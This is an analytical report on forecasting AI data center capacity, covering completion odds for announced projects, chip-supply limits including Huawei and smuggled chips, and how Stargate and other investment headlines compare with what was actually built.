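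Public counts don't yet show how much of the 2026 capacity has opened. SynMax's tally of about 10 GW covers September 2025 to June 2026, so it includes part of 2025. Vincent (2026), in *CBRE*, gives 10.9 GW for the first half of 2026, but this is the total capacity, including old buildings, in what the real-estate firm CBRE calls primary markets. The full-year forecasts from SynMax and SemiAnalysis both exceed the 12 GW on Sightline's American list, and either could come true even if half the listed projects were late.

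Weighting announced projects by their chance of completion leaves out projects the tracker hasn't heard of yet. Some of those will also open, so the estimate needs a further term for them. Brandsaas and colleagues include one in their forecast of spending. New plans take about a year to reach construction, so they hardly affect the forecast for the next twelve months, but they dominate it after that. Forecast annual investment at the end of 2027 is about $360 billion if new plans arrive at a quarter of the recent pace, and about $930 billion if they arrive at double the recent pace.

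### Late or canceled

A delay lowers a project's chance of completion by early dates but may not change its chance by later ones, while a cancellation lowers both permanently. Many published counts combine the two. Fortune (2026) reported that the research firm Data Center Watch found at least 75 projects delayed or canceled by opponents and other obstacles in the first quarter of 2026. A tracker can't tell from this total how much to subtract from an estimate for 2030.

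Sightline counts delays and cancellations separately. In 2025, 26 percent of the capacity it expected was late, and developers pushed back the opening dates of another 10 percent of projects. Developers canceled nine of the 777 projects in its database, or about 1 percent. Brandsaas and colleagues at the Federal Reserve found a rate of 33 percent, but Sightline's projects were at most about two years old, and the Federal Reserve study waits four years before counting a plan as abandoned. Many of the projects that developers will abandon have not reached that age.

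Recent projects also make up a growing share of the pipeline. *Q4 2026 Data Center Activity Report* (Hispa, 2026) counts 3,045 American projects that are not yet operating. Developers announced 819 projects in the first ten months of 2026, more than in all of 2025. Dividing finished projects by all announced ones would give a low completion rate even if every project were eventually finished. When estimating the abandonment rate, Brandsaas and colleagues avoid this problem by leaving out recent plans whose outcome is still unknown.

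Cancellations can also come in bursts. In Georgia, developers canceled 6 GW of projects for large power users in the three months to September 30, 2025 (Robb, 2026, *Why Half of All Planned Mega Data Centers May Never Be Built*). Some canceled capacity reappears elsewhere. Knuhtsen and colleagues describe developers who withdraw a proposal before a hostile vote and file it again in a friendlier county. This lowers the share of announced sites that get built, but doesn't reduce how much the company will build.

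### A worked example

Sightline's worldwide list for 2026 is simple enough to calculate by hand. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the projects under construction in February had a 90 percent chance of operating by the end of the year and the rest had a 20 percent chance:

5 GW × 0.90 + 11 GW × 0.20 = 4.5 GW + 2.2 GW = 6.7 GW

Other odds of completion give quite different totals. The last two rows also depend on assumed odds. Counting only visible construction assumes that the other announced projects have no chance of completion, and counting every announcement assumes that all of them are certain to be completed.

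| Odds if under construction | Odds if only announced | Expected capacity |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 20% | 6.7 GW |
| 70% | 20% | 5.7 GW |
| 90% | 10% | 5.6 GW |
| 90% | 40% | 8.9 GW |
| 100% | 0% | 5.0 GW |
| 100% | 100% | 16.0 GW |

Changing the announced projects' chance of completion by ten percentage points changes the estimated total by 1.1 GW, compared with 0.5 GW for the projects under construction. The estimate is therefore most sensitive to the announced projects' chance of completion, which trackers know least about.

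Sightline's forecast implies higher odds than the 20 percent in the example. If 30 to 50 percent of the 16 GW is late, 8 to 11.2 GW opens on time. Even if every site under construction finishes, 27 to 56 percent of the remaining 11 GW must also open by December for the forecast to hold. Yet Sightline saw no construction on those sites in February, and it says construction typically takes 12 to 18 months. Either builders were already at work on many of them, which would support the criticism from Knuhtsen and colleagues, or the forecast was too optimistic.

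### When projects fail together

The expected total doesn't depend on whether projects succeed or fail independently, but the range around it does. If the 16 GW were made up of 160 projects of 100 MW each, with the same 90 and 20 percent odds and independent outcomes, unexpected completions and failures would mostly offset each other. The total would then have a 90 percent chance of falling between about 5.9 and 7.5 GW.

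Now suppose that transformers are equally likely to be plentiful or scarce. If they are plentiful, the chance of completion is 95 percent for projects under construction and 35 percent for the others. If they are scarce, the chances are 85 and 5 percent. Each project's average chance and the expected total of 6.7 GW stay the same. But the likely result is now about 8.6 GW if transformers are plentiful and 4.8 GW if they are scarce. The 90 percent range runs from roughly 4.4 to 9.3 GW, about three times as wide as before, and a total near 6.7 GW is now very unlikely.

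The reason lies in the formula for the variance, the standard measure of spread:

Variance = Σ sizeᵢ² pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) + Σ sizeᵢ sizeⱼ cov(i, j)

The first sum adds up each project's own risk. The second adds the covariance, cov(i, j), for every ordered pair of different projects, which is positive when the two tend to succeed or fail together. With 160 projects there are 25,440 such pairs, so even a weak correlation between projects can outweigh all the individual risks combined.

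A shortage of transformers can delay many projects at once. Knuhtsen and colleagues report waits of three to five years for one type of bushing, a small part that manufacturers need to complete a transformer. Several large manufacturers are booked for three to four years. But if a developer drops its order, the manufacturer sells the slot to the next buyer, so one project's failure helps another succeed. When equipment is the limit, the number of transformers may predict total capacity better than the odds of individual projects do.

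Funding problems can also affect many projects at once. Brandsaas and colleagues note that developers might abandon more projects if investors came to expect less from AI, but their simulation barely allows for this. It treats each project's outcome as independent, and across its 1,000 runs the overall abandonment rate varies by only about one percentage point around 33 percent. Actual yearly rates have ranged from about 20 to 45 percent, and a rate of 45 percent would cut expected investment by 18 percent. The simulation's 90 percent range for annual investment in the second quarter of 2026 was already wide, from $240 billion to $450 billion. A few giant projects such as Stargate cause much of that spread, because there are too few of them for their individual outcomes to average out. More realistic variation in the abandonment rate would widen the range further.

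### Projects without precedent

Critics can accept the weighting formula but reject the completion odds used in it, because those odds come from projects unlike the ones developers now propose. The "large" plans in the Federal Reserve study averaged $0.7 billion, which would pay for about 18 MW of AI data center today at Epoch AI's estimate of $38 billion per gigawatt. BloombergNEF compared each of the 100 largest American projects with the biggest project its developer had previously delivered, and the median ratio rose from 2.1 in early 2015 to 8.7 in late 2025. Past abandonment rates hardly varied with project size, but the sample included almost no gigawatt campuses, so it can't show whether the same is true of them.

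Even last year's results may be a poor guide to completion odds. Sightline analyst Olivia Wang said in Latitude Media's *Up to half of the world's data centers may be delayed* (2026) that developers had planned the 2025 projects two or three years earlier, before the surge in AI demand and the current shortages of labor and equipment. Shortages should lower the odds, while strong demand and plentiful capital should raise them, so the net effect is unclear. BloombergNEF's low forecast for 2025 suggests that demand was the stronger force, at least that year.

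John O'Brien of Uptime Intelligence, a data center research group, told Robb that about as many giant proposals had stalled or made little progress as had moved ahead quickly. He still expects an "unprecedented and rapid increase" in capacity over the next five years, even if many projects fail. Other estimates also show rapid growth. TechInsights' *Made in China, Fueled by the Gulf* (2026) forecasts more than 100 GW of new capacity worldwide within five years, out of more than 200 GW announced. Jefferies considers 15 to 20 GW a year realistic for the United States, at most half of the 40 GW a year that some forecasts show for 2027 and 2028. At that pace, the country would still add 75 to 100 GW to its 47 GW by the end of 2030.

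O'Brien is probably right about growth, but that doesn't show that the odds assigned to projects are right. BloombergNEF expects 118 GW of American capacity in 2030 and S&P expects more than 180, according to Utility Dive. Both would be unprecedented, but knowing that would do little to help a government choose a figure for a treaty. Seven months earlier, BloombergNEF had forecast only about 78 GW, and it raised its forecast mainly because developers had since announced another 101 GW. Weighting reduces the effect of each announcement, but a surge of speculative projects still raises the estimate unless the forecaster lowers the odds as announcements multiply.

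## The case for counting chips instead of sites

Every AI campus needs advanced chips, and only a few factories make them. The number of chips those factories have shipped sets an upper limit on AI computing capacity, and speculative announcements don't change it. A tracker who knows that number can work out the limit without judging whether any announced project will be built.

### Why treaty inspectors might follow chips

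In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart recommend that inspectors track chips from the factory onward rather than rely on finding secret data centers. Their main worry is distributed training, in which several data centers train one AI model together. A state could split 100,000 H100s for a forbidden training run across 20 sites, with 5,000 at each. Even if this made the run 30 percent more expensive, a government could afford it. Each site would need about 6 MW, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes, and some 500 data centers worldwide already have more than 10 MW. The computation chips do per watt also grows about 1.6 times each year, so sites with the same computing capacity will need less power and be easier to overlook.

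A search for buildings would also include many data centers that don't do AI work. Scher and Thiergart cite a 2024 estimate that more than 80 percent of data center power went to work other than AI. If a treaty covered every site above 5 MW, inspectors would have to visit hundreds or thousands of data centers, including some that run classified government networks, and would find no AI chips at most of them.

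Chip production is far more concentrated than data center construction. Fewer than 20 fabrication plants matter, so inspectors could count new chips as they leave the plants. Visits and cameras would then confirm that the chips stay in their declared data centers. Hardware that reports a chip's location could confirm this remotely, but it needs better protection first, because anyone who extracted the chip's secret key could fake the location. Scher and Thiergart would still monitor construction, and they think that watching data centers may be enough for domestic rules, where evasion on this scale is less likely.

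These arguments assume a treaty that opens factories to inspectors. Today's trackers have no such access and must estimate chip numbers from financial reports and leaks, so their totals are much less exact than a factory count would be.

### How Epoch AI estimates sales

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* covers Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei, which together account for most of the world's AI computing capacity. For Nvidia, the researchers divide revenue by estimated chip prices. They can check the result against Nvidia's statement that it had shipped 4 million Hopper chips, a generation that includes the H100, and 3 million newer Blackwell chips through October 2025. For Google's TPUs, they start from the revenue of Broadcom, which supplies the chips.

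*AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) uses a quite different method for Amazon. It starts with about 1.3 million Trainium2 chips at two data center campuses, in Indiana and Mississippi, and assumes that these are roughly half of all the Trainium2 chips in use. The chip count for Amazon is therefore largely a site count. Epoch AI is least confident in this estimate and most confident in Nvidia's. Most of its 90 percent intervals extend by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction.

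### From chip sales to gigawatts

Epoch AI's formula converts a number of chips into the power a data center needs to run them:

IT power = number of chips × server power per chip × 1.14

Server power includes the processors, memory and networking in the same server as the AI chip. Epoch AI usually uses 1.14 to account for other IT equipment.

For 2026, Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia will ship 5.9 million chips, mostly Blackwell Ultra and its successor, Rubin. The figures for Stargate's Abilene site give a rough value for server power. If the site's 1,019,000 H100e consist of Blackwell chips worth 2.5 H100e each, it has about 408,000 chips. Dividing 824 MW by that number gives 2.02 kilowatts of IT power per chip, or 1.77 kilowatts of server power before the factor of 1.14. The rest is multiplication:

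1. Server power: 5.9 million × 1.77 kW = 10.4 GW
2. IT power: 10.4 GW × 1.14 = 11.9 GW
3. Total facility power, at a peak PUE of 1.2 to 1.4: 14 to 17 GW

This figure is probably too low for Nvidia, since Rubin chips draw more power than Blackwell chips, and it leaves out every other chipmaker. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026. If each needed as much power as a Blackwell chip, they would require another 1.6 GW of IT power.

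Sightline Climate's list had 16 GW due worldwide in 2026. Nvidia's chips could fill nearly all of that, so the chip count gives no reason to doubt the list. If much of the capacity fails to open, the cause will more likely be a lack of finished buildings with power than a lack of chips. Jefferies' figure of 24 GW for the United States is above Nvidia's range, but it probably includes data centers for ordinary cloud services, which don't need AI chips. Announcement lists seldom separate these from AI data centers, so a total above the chip limit doesn't prove that any project is fictitious.

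The calculation above uses chips sold in calendar 2026 for simplicity. With Epoch AI's one-quarter lag between sale and installation, the chips that start running in 2026 are those sold from October 2025 to September 2026. The computing power of newly sold chips doubles every nine months, so moving the window by one quarter changes the total in H100e by about 26 percent. The change in gigawatts is smaller, because Nvidia's shipments are growing by only about 31 percent this year and much of the extra computing power comes from better chips.

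The limit is more useful for later years, when announced capacity grows faster than chip supply. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's output to rise from 23 million H100e in 2026 to nearly 100 million in 2028. If computation per watt improves by a factor of 1.6 a year, the 2028 chips would need about 1.7 times as much power as the 2026 chips, or 24 to 28 GW of total facility power. The United States has had 72 percent of AI computing capacity since 2022, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. If other makers' chips add another 50 percent to the power needed and the United States gets 72 percent of the total, American data centers would receive enough chips for 26 to 31 GW.

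Some forecasts show the country adding 40 GW that year. Ordinary data centers would have to account for the other 9 to 14 GW, but Jefferies counted only 8.9 GW of new capacity of all kinds in 2025. The forecasts look too high, though this calculation relies on several rough assumptions, and a large increase in Google's or Amazon's chip orders could change the result.

### Chips at Huawei's Horinger campus

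Chip supply is a tighter limit in China. Nvidia told investors it was "effectively foreclosed" from the country's data center market, as Tom's Hardware reported, so legal imports add little new capacity. Shilov (2026), in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*, reported in September that Huawei, the largest domestic supplier, couldn't meet demand even at home.

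*What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) examines one of the largest sites that use Huawei's chips. The campus has three zones of nearly identical three-story buildings. One zone has so few cooling towers that the researchers ruled out powerful AI chips there. They found four apparently complete buildings in the other two zones, with enough cooling for 286 MW of IT power. Three of the four were operating, and after adjusting for partly empty racks, Epoch AI puts the campus at 170 MW.

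To estimate Horinger's computing capacity, Cottier and Bye matched the opening date of each building with the chips Huawei was selling four months earlier. They concluded that about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older 910B chips were running. Together these are equivalent to 81,000 H100e, with a 90 percent interval of 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2, the world's largest AI data center. They also searched China's main data center hubs and found only two other sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger.

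They then compared the result with Huawei's total sales. Huawei had sold an estimated 907,000 of the 910C chips by the end of March 2026, so Horinger would have used about 11 percent of them. That share is plausible, but 5 or 25 percent would have been too, so the comparison could only have exposed a very large error.

### How much announced Chinese capacity could be filled

Epoch AI's median estimate is that Huawei will produce 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 Nvidia H100s, or less than 4 percent of Nvidia's output. The main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, which sits in stacks beside the processor and supplies it with data. Chinese firms stockpiled more than 10 million foreign stacks before American export controls took effect in December 2024, but Epoch AI expects that stock to run out this year.

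| Chip | Estimated 2026 output | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | slower memory, probably Chinese |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | foreign stockpile and HBM smuggled in 2025 |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | smuggled HBM |

Epoch AI's figures for Horinger imply about 1.5 kilowatts of IT power per 910C, and about 1.8 kilowatts per 950DT in a planned building. If the 950PR needs as much power as the 950DT, Huawei's whole output for 2026 could use roughly 2.6 gigawatts of IT power.

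Some Chinese plans are large compared with that. The data center company VNET has a 10 GW program that runs to 2036, and Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* puts the company's Inner Mongolia campus at 221 MW today. At this year's rate, the full program would take three or four years of Huawei's entire production. VNET could still get that many chips over a decade, but it would have to compete for them with every other Chinese customer.

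One of those customers, the AI developer DeepSeek, plans a data center of about a gigawatt in the same region. TechNode (2026) reported that DeepSeek intends to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DT chips there to run its models for users, on a schedule that depends on how many Huawei can make. The order equals half of Epoch AI's estimate of this year's 950DT output, but the chips would draw less than 300 MW. The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre* reports that partial operation is expected in late 2027 or early 2028, so DeepSeek doesn't need all the chips this year. A tracker could reasonably count the first 300 MW as likely and give the rest of the gigawatt much lower odds for 2028.

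Other announcements fit within the limit. The Next Web also reports that Inner Mongolia has signed about $27 billion of AI computing projects. At Epoch AI's usual cost of $38 billion per gigawatt, this would pay for about 0.7 GW of IT power, a little over a quarter of what Huawei's chips could fill this year.

Chip supply in later years depends on Chinese memory factories. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei could make about 1 million H100e in 2028 if it used only Chinese HBM. Even if those chips were no more efficient than the 950DT, they would fill at most about 3.6 GW of data center capacity. In an optimistic scenario for Chinese memory production, Huawei's output reaches 12 to 18 million H100e in 2030. A tracker can therefore be fairly confident that chip supply will limit Chinese construction in 2028, but not that it will in 2030.

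### Smuggled, uncounted and stored chips

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* adds up the computing capacity available to Chinese companies from every source. Its ranges are 90 percent intervals.

| Source | Median, H100e | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 |
| Domestic chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 |
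| Chips used remotely in other countries | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

Only the first three rows cover chips in China, and they total about 1.8 million H100e. The full 2.8 million includes chips in Malaysia and elsewhere, so it is the wrong figure for judging whether Chinese campuses could be real. But for a study of what Chinese developers can train, the remote chips may matter as much as those in China.

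The range for smuggled chips is the widest relative to its median, and a single news story can move the estimates. ChinaTalk raised its median for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e after prosecutors alleged a $2.6 billion plot at the server maker Supermicro. Epoch AI's median for all smuggling through 2025 is 660,000 H100e, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Customs records support the view that smuggling is substantial. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Smuggling affects national totals but not the world total, because Nvidia's reported revenue includes the chips wherever they end up.

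Unknown domestic production can also make the world total wrong. For 2025, SemiAnalysis counted 805,000 Huawei Ascend chips, while the U.S. Commerce Department counted only 200,000. You et al. suspect that the department counted only chips made entirely in China. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) reported that Huawei had used a proxy company to obtain about 3 million dies, the pieces of silicon that do the computing, from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. RAND estimated that these dies could provide as much computing power as a million H100s. A count limited to Chinese factories would miss them. Epoch AI's sales data also omit smaller Chinese chip designers, which by ChinaTalk's figures add nearly 30 percent to Huawei's total.

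A chip count can also include chips that aren't running. Epoch AI counts chips once they are delivered and ready to install, even if their owner has nowhere to plug them in, and its figures for 2025 suggest there could be many of these. It estimates that all the AI chips sold through that year would need 30 GW of total facility power, or about 21 GW of IT power using its standard factors. Epoch AI also found that the world's stock of AI computing capacity tripled in 2025, so chips sold that year account for up to two-thirds of the 21 GW, or 14 GW. Sightline and Jefferies counted only 6 to 8.9 GW of new data center capacity. Some of the difference may be chips in storage, but owners also put new chips into older buildings and into sites too small for Sightline's list. A chip total is therefore an upper limit on operational capacity, and the true figure may be well below it.

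### Using both kinds of evidence

Even a perfect chip total can't show which announced campuses are real. Suppose developers have announced two 1 GW campuses, but the available chips would fill only 1.2 GW, so the campuses can't both be full. If satellite images show cooling for 1 GW at the first campus and bare ground at the second, the tracker can provisionally assign 1 GW of chips to the first. The other 0.2 GW of chips must be in storage or at a site that isn't on the list.

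A site's power and cooling limit how many chips it can run, and all sites together can't run more chips than manufacturers delivered early enough to be installed. Epoch AI's database accounts for fewer chips than have been sold because it is incomplete. An earlier list, compiled for *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), covered an even smaller share, with more than 500 systems that held an estimated 10 to 20 percent of the world's AI supercomputer capacity.

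The comparison can also cast doubt on a site that looks on track in overhead images. Epoch AI projects that VNET's campus will grow from 123,000 to 388,000 H100e by late 2027 and assumes that it uses 910C chips. At 0.76 H100e per chip, the expansion would take about 350,000 more 910Cs. That is around 80 percent of Huawei's estimated 910C output for 2026, and Huawei should have no foreign memory left for the chip after that year. The buildings may well be finished on time, but VNET will probably have to fill many of them with other chips or leave them partly empty.

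Agreement between the two methods is weaker evidence when one uses data from the other. Cottier and Bye used Huawei's sales to decide which chips were at Horinger, and Epoch AI used Amazon's campuses to estimate Amazon's sales. If Epoch AI overestimated the number of chips in Indiana, its total for Amazon is also too high, and comparing the two figures would not reveal the mistake.

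## What investment headlines and canceled leases reveal about capacity

Stargate is almost halfway through its four years, so its announcement can now be compared with the data centers finished so far. In January 2025, OpenAI wrote in *Announcing The Stargate Project* that Stargate, a new company, "intends to invest" $500 billion over four years in American data centers for OpenAI, including $100 billion "immediately". The first funders were SoftBank, OpenAI, Oracle and the Abu Dhabi investment firm MGX. OpenAI did not give a capacity in gigawatts or a location more exact than Texas.

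Data Center Dynamics guessed correctly that Stargate's Texas site was Oracle's existing project in Abilene. According to Epoch AI, builders had started clearing land there in May 2024, almost eight months before Stargate was announced. Anyone who already tracked Abilene and added Stargate as a new project was counting the same buildings twice.

### What OpenAI promised and what builders finished

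In July 2025, Quartz relayed a Wall Street Journal report that SoftBank and OpenAI hadn't completed a single data center deal for Stargate and now hoped to finish one small data center by the end of the year, probably in Ohio. That same month, OpenAI's *Stargate advances with 4.5 GW partnership with Oracle* (2025) announced an agreement for 4.5 GW of additional capacity. It also described the January commitment as $500 billion for 10 GW, though the original announcement didn't include the 10 GW figure.

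In September, OpenAI (2025) named five more Stargate sites and put the project's planned capacity at nearly 7 GW. It expected over 5.5 GW from three Oracle sites and an expansion at Abilene, and 1.5 GW from two SoftBank sites. Those figures already add up to 7 GW, though OpenAI said its total also included the original Abilene campus and projects with CoreWeave. It may have counted the campus within the 5.5 GW. If so, a tracker who added the campus separately would have overcounted planned capacity by about 1.2 GW.

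Skeptics of the Stargate joint venture had new evidence in 2026. The Decoder relayed accounts from three people involved, who said that the venture had hired no staff and was not developing any data centers. They also said that lenders had refused to finance OpenAI's attempt to build its own data centers. Tom's Hardware relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had in practice abandoned the venture for separate deals with Oracle and others. OpenAI called Stargate an "umbrella for our compute strategy".

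These reports about the joint venture are probably correct, but they are weak evidence about capacity. Developers such as Crusoe, Vantage and Related Digital were constructing the buildings under their own contracts and didn't need the venture to have staff. In April 2026 Epoch AI found activity at all seven of Stargate's American sites and concluded that the project was "more than pure ambition".

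The table gives the planned total facility power from that review, with the latest known state of each site.

| Site | Planned | Latest known state |
|---|---|---|
| Abilene, Texas | 1.2 GW | all eight buildings probably operating (November 2026) |
| Shackelford County, Texas | 2.0 GW | nothing operating (July 2026) |
| Doña Ana County, New Mexico | 2.2 GW | structural work, no finished roofs (June 2026) |
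| Milam County, Texas | 1.2 GW | steel frame and roofing on the first building (March 2026) |
| Port Washington, Wisconsin | 1.3 GW | foundations (February 2026) |
| Saline Township, Michigan | 1.4 GW | foundations (March 2026) |
| Lordstown, Ohio | under 0.3 GW | some cleared land (February 2026) |

Abilene is the best evidence for those who defend the announced $500 billion. The site grew from bare ground to an estimated 824 MW of IT power in 29 months, and OpenAI trained GPT-5.5 there. But Epoch AI estimates the capital cost of the whole campus at $31.2 billion, about 6 percent of the announced sum. Money has gone into the other sites too, though none had an operating building when Epoch AI last reported on them.

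Lordstown has fallen furthest short of what OpenAI announced. In September 2025, OpenAI said SoftBank had broken ground there on a data center that was on track to operate in 2026. Five months later, the site still had only some cleared land. It is mainly a factory for AI servers, and Lordstown has since banned future data centers.

Vantage, the developer of the Shackelford campus, promised to deliver the first building in late 2026. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford* cites a state filing that puts the building's completion in February 2027 and allows six more months to install and test equipment, so the first 140 MW of IT power should arrive in August 2027. Tom's Hardware reported that SynMax also thought 2027 was more realistic, but the article gave late 2026 as the delivery date for the entire 1.4 GW campus. Anyone who relied on that date would have expected ten times the capacity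 Vantage had promised for 2026, and would then have recorded a much larger delay than the real one.

The Wisconsin site could also miss its planned start in the second half of 2027 because regulators hadn't approved the power infrastructure needed to connect it, ServerNews' *Крупный ИИ ЦОД Oracle в Висконсине не хотят подключать к электросети* (2026) reported in October. For the New Mexico site, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* describes graded building pads and structural work in a June image. Epoch AI considers this progress consistent with completion in 2028, but the image can't show whether the site will have gas for its fuel cells.

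OpenAI measures progress by the capacity it has secured, which may not be built yet. In *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (2026), published in late April, the company said it had committed to "securing" 10 GW by 2029 and had already passed that mark. Epoch AI estimated that month that 0.3 GW was operating at Abilene. Both figures can be right, because OpenAI can secure capacity with a contract years before anyone builds it, and its total may include CoreWeave and other suppliers. OpenAI also said it had added more than 3 GW in the previous 90 days. If the total was only slightly above 10 GW, it had been about 7 GW in January, the same as in September, and OpenAI would have missed its earlier aim of securing all 10 GW by the end of 2025.

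The plans are still changing. *OpenAI weighs reviewing data center plans for 2027* (Radar Digital, November 2026) reported that OpenAI was discussing whether to revise the capacity it expects in 2027, after candidates who favor restrictions on data centers won American elections.

### Converting dollars into gigawatts

Someone who had only the January headline could have divided it by a typical cost, such as the $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power that Epoch AI uses, or its equivalent of about $30 billion per gigawatt of total facility power:

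$500 billion ÷ $38 billion per GW = 13.2 GW of IT power

$500 billion ÷ $30 billion per GW = 16.7 GW of total facility power

Both results describe the same hypothetical data centers, and both exceed Stargate's 10 GW target. OpenAI hasn't specified which kind of power the target refers to. The conversion is 32 percent too high if the target is for IT power and 67 percent too high if it is for total facility power.

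OpenAI's target implies $50 billion per gigawatt, $12 billion to $20 billion more than Epoch AI's rates. New power plants explain only part of the difference. The owner of a 10 GW campus in Ohio that OpenAI leased in August 2026 plans a $33 billion power plant and $4.2 billion of transmission lines (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*). That comes to $3.7 billion per gigawatt. OpenAI may also have included financing, replacement chips or a margin for rising prices, or it may have just chosen a round number.

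Other announcements imply very different costs per gigawatt because the money pays for different things. *OpenAI is spending $30 billion* (Collins, 2026) reported a 3.2 GW campus in Georgia. Data Center Frontier's *Scaling Stargate* gives $25 billion for Vantage's campus in Shackelford County. Bisnow's *OpenAI Identifies 5 New Data Center Sites For $500B Stargate Venture* gives $165 billion for the New Mexico campus, now planned at 2.45 GW.

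| Announcement | Dollars | Capacity | Dollars per GW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate as a whole | $500 billion | 10 GW | $50 billion |
| OpenAI's agreement with Oracle | over $300 billion | up to 4.5 GW | $67 billion |
| New Mexico campus | $165 billion | 2.45 GW | $67 billion |
| Shackelford campus | $25 billion | 1.4 GW | $18 billion |
| Georgia campus | $30 billion | 3.2 GW | $9 billion |

The two lowest rates are close to the $12 billion per gigawatt that Epoch AI allows for land, buildings and utility works, so those sums probably leave out the chips. Epoch AI's own estimate for Shackelford, including chips, is $53 billion. OpenAI's agreement with Oracle, which has the highest rate, covers five years of business, so it probably includes electricity, staff and Oracle's profit as well as equipment.

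The standard rate gives 0.8 GW for the Georgia headline, a quarter of the stated capacity, and 7.9 GW for the Oracle agreement, which is 75 percent too high. A tracker who doesn't know what the money pays for therefore can't tell whether the estimate is too high or too low. If a company has published both gigawatts and dollars, the gigawatts are the better starting point.

### Ceilings, letters of intent and repeated announcements

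In July 2025, OpenAI described its agreement with Oracle as 4.5 GW. In September, it described the agreement as "up to" 4.5 GW. The September announcement also included a "potential" 600 MW expansion at Abilene and two sites that "can scale" to 1.5 GW within 18 months. The September figures are all upper limits, but a database with only one column for capacity will record them as planned capacity.

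The best-known ceiling was in a letter of intent, which describes a deal that companies hope to sign. In September 2025, OpenAI (2025) announced such a letter with Nvidia for at least 10 GW of data centers. Nvidia intended to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, releasing the money as each gigawatt went into service. The companies expected to settle the details within weeks but did not. In February 2026, Fortune (2026) quoted Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, as saying the investment was "never a commitment". According to ITdaily's *Nvidia won’t invest $100 billion in OpenAI after all*, the companies replaced it with a simpler $30 billion investment.

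A $70 billion cut in Nvidia's promised investment doesn't imply a 70 percent cut in capacity, because the money would have gone to OpenAI as a company, and OpenAI can pay for data centers in other ways. Six months later, Nvidia backed the first 4.25 GW of the Ohio campus, reportedly agreeing to cover up to $105 billion if the owner, SB Energy, has to sell the site at a loss. That sum doesn't belong in an investment total, because Nvidia would pay it only if the project went badly.

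It was also unclear whether the 10 GW in Nvidia's letter was new. OpenAI wrote that the partnership "complements" its work with Oracle, SoftBank and the other Stargate partners. Nvidia makes chips, and most of Stargate's data centers will need them, so the letter could have covered much of the same capacity as Stargate's 10 GW. Adding the two gives 20 GW, but the true total might have been little more than 10 GW.

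Headlines usually leave out the schedule as well. They put the Ohio campus at 10 GW, which is OpenAI's figure for the energy infrastructure that will support it. The first 800 MW of computing capacity should open in 2028, and construction will continue through 2032. Counting the full 10 GW in 2028 would overstate that year's capacity more than twelvefold.

Several companies can also announce the same campus. A developer announces it to attract tenants and lenders, a cloud provider to show investors its growth, and an AI company to show that it will have enough computing power. In New Mexico, Stack Infrastructure and BorderPlex Digital Assets are developing Project Jupiter, a subsidiary of Blue Owl Capital is responsible for construction, Oracle has signed an 18-year lease, and OpenAI will use the chips. The companies may also use different names for the same site. Vantage calls the Shackelford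 site Frontier and the Wisconsin site Lighthouse, while OpenAI calls both Stargate. If a tracker counted Shackelford's 1.4 GW once each for Vantage, Oracle and OpenAI, it would record 4.2 GW for a single campus.

Merging entries that look alike can lead to undercounting. Epoch AI lists the Shackelford campus under Abilene, though it is 20 km from the original Abilene campus, and Data Center Frontier describes it as an extension of the greater Abilene area. A tracker who mistook the two campuses for one would miss 1.4 GW. Matching announcements by coordinates is safer than matching them by name or town.

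### Britain's £31 billion package

During President Trump's state visit in September 2025, American companies pledged £31 billion ($42.3 billion) for AI projects in the United Kingdom. Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft pledged £22 billion of that over four years. Microsoft's plan centered on working with the British company Nscale to build a supercomputer in Essex with more than 23,000 AI chips. OpenAI, Nvidia and Nscale announced a separate project, Stargate UK.

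RUSI's *A Big, Beautiful US Investment Boost for the UK Tech Sector?* lists £22 billion from Microsoft, £11 billion from Nvidia and £5 billion from Google. These add up to £38 billion, which doesn't match the national figure. Microsoft was working with Nvidia and Nscale, so some chips may have been counted twice, as Microsoft's spending and as Nvidia's contribution.

At Epoch AI's rate, the package's £31 billion ($42.3 billion) would buy 1.1 GW of IT power. Stargate UK was to have up to 8,000 chips by early 2026 and perhaps 31,000 later. At about 2 kW per chip, as at Abilene, those 31,000 and Microsoft's 23,000 would need roughly 110 MW, a tenth as much. The £31 billion was therefore a poor guide to AI capacity. This doesn't show that anyone exaggerated, because the package also paid for Google's data center, ordinary cloud services and quantum technologies.

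Very little of this was visible on the ground in 2026. When Guardian reporter Aisha Down visited the site of the Essex supercomputer in March, she found a working scaffolding yard and no evidence of construction (The Next Web, 2026). In April, Bloomberg's *OpenAI Pauses Stargate UK Data Center Citing Energy Costs* (2026) reported that OpenAI had paused its British project until energy costs and regulation improved. In October, Cawley's *Nvidia-backed Neocloud Nscale faces years of delay* (2026) reported that Nscale couldn't get enough grid power for what it had called the UK's largest AI supercomputer.

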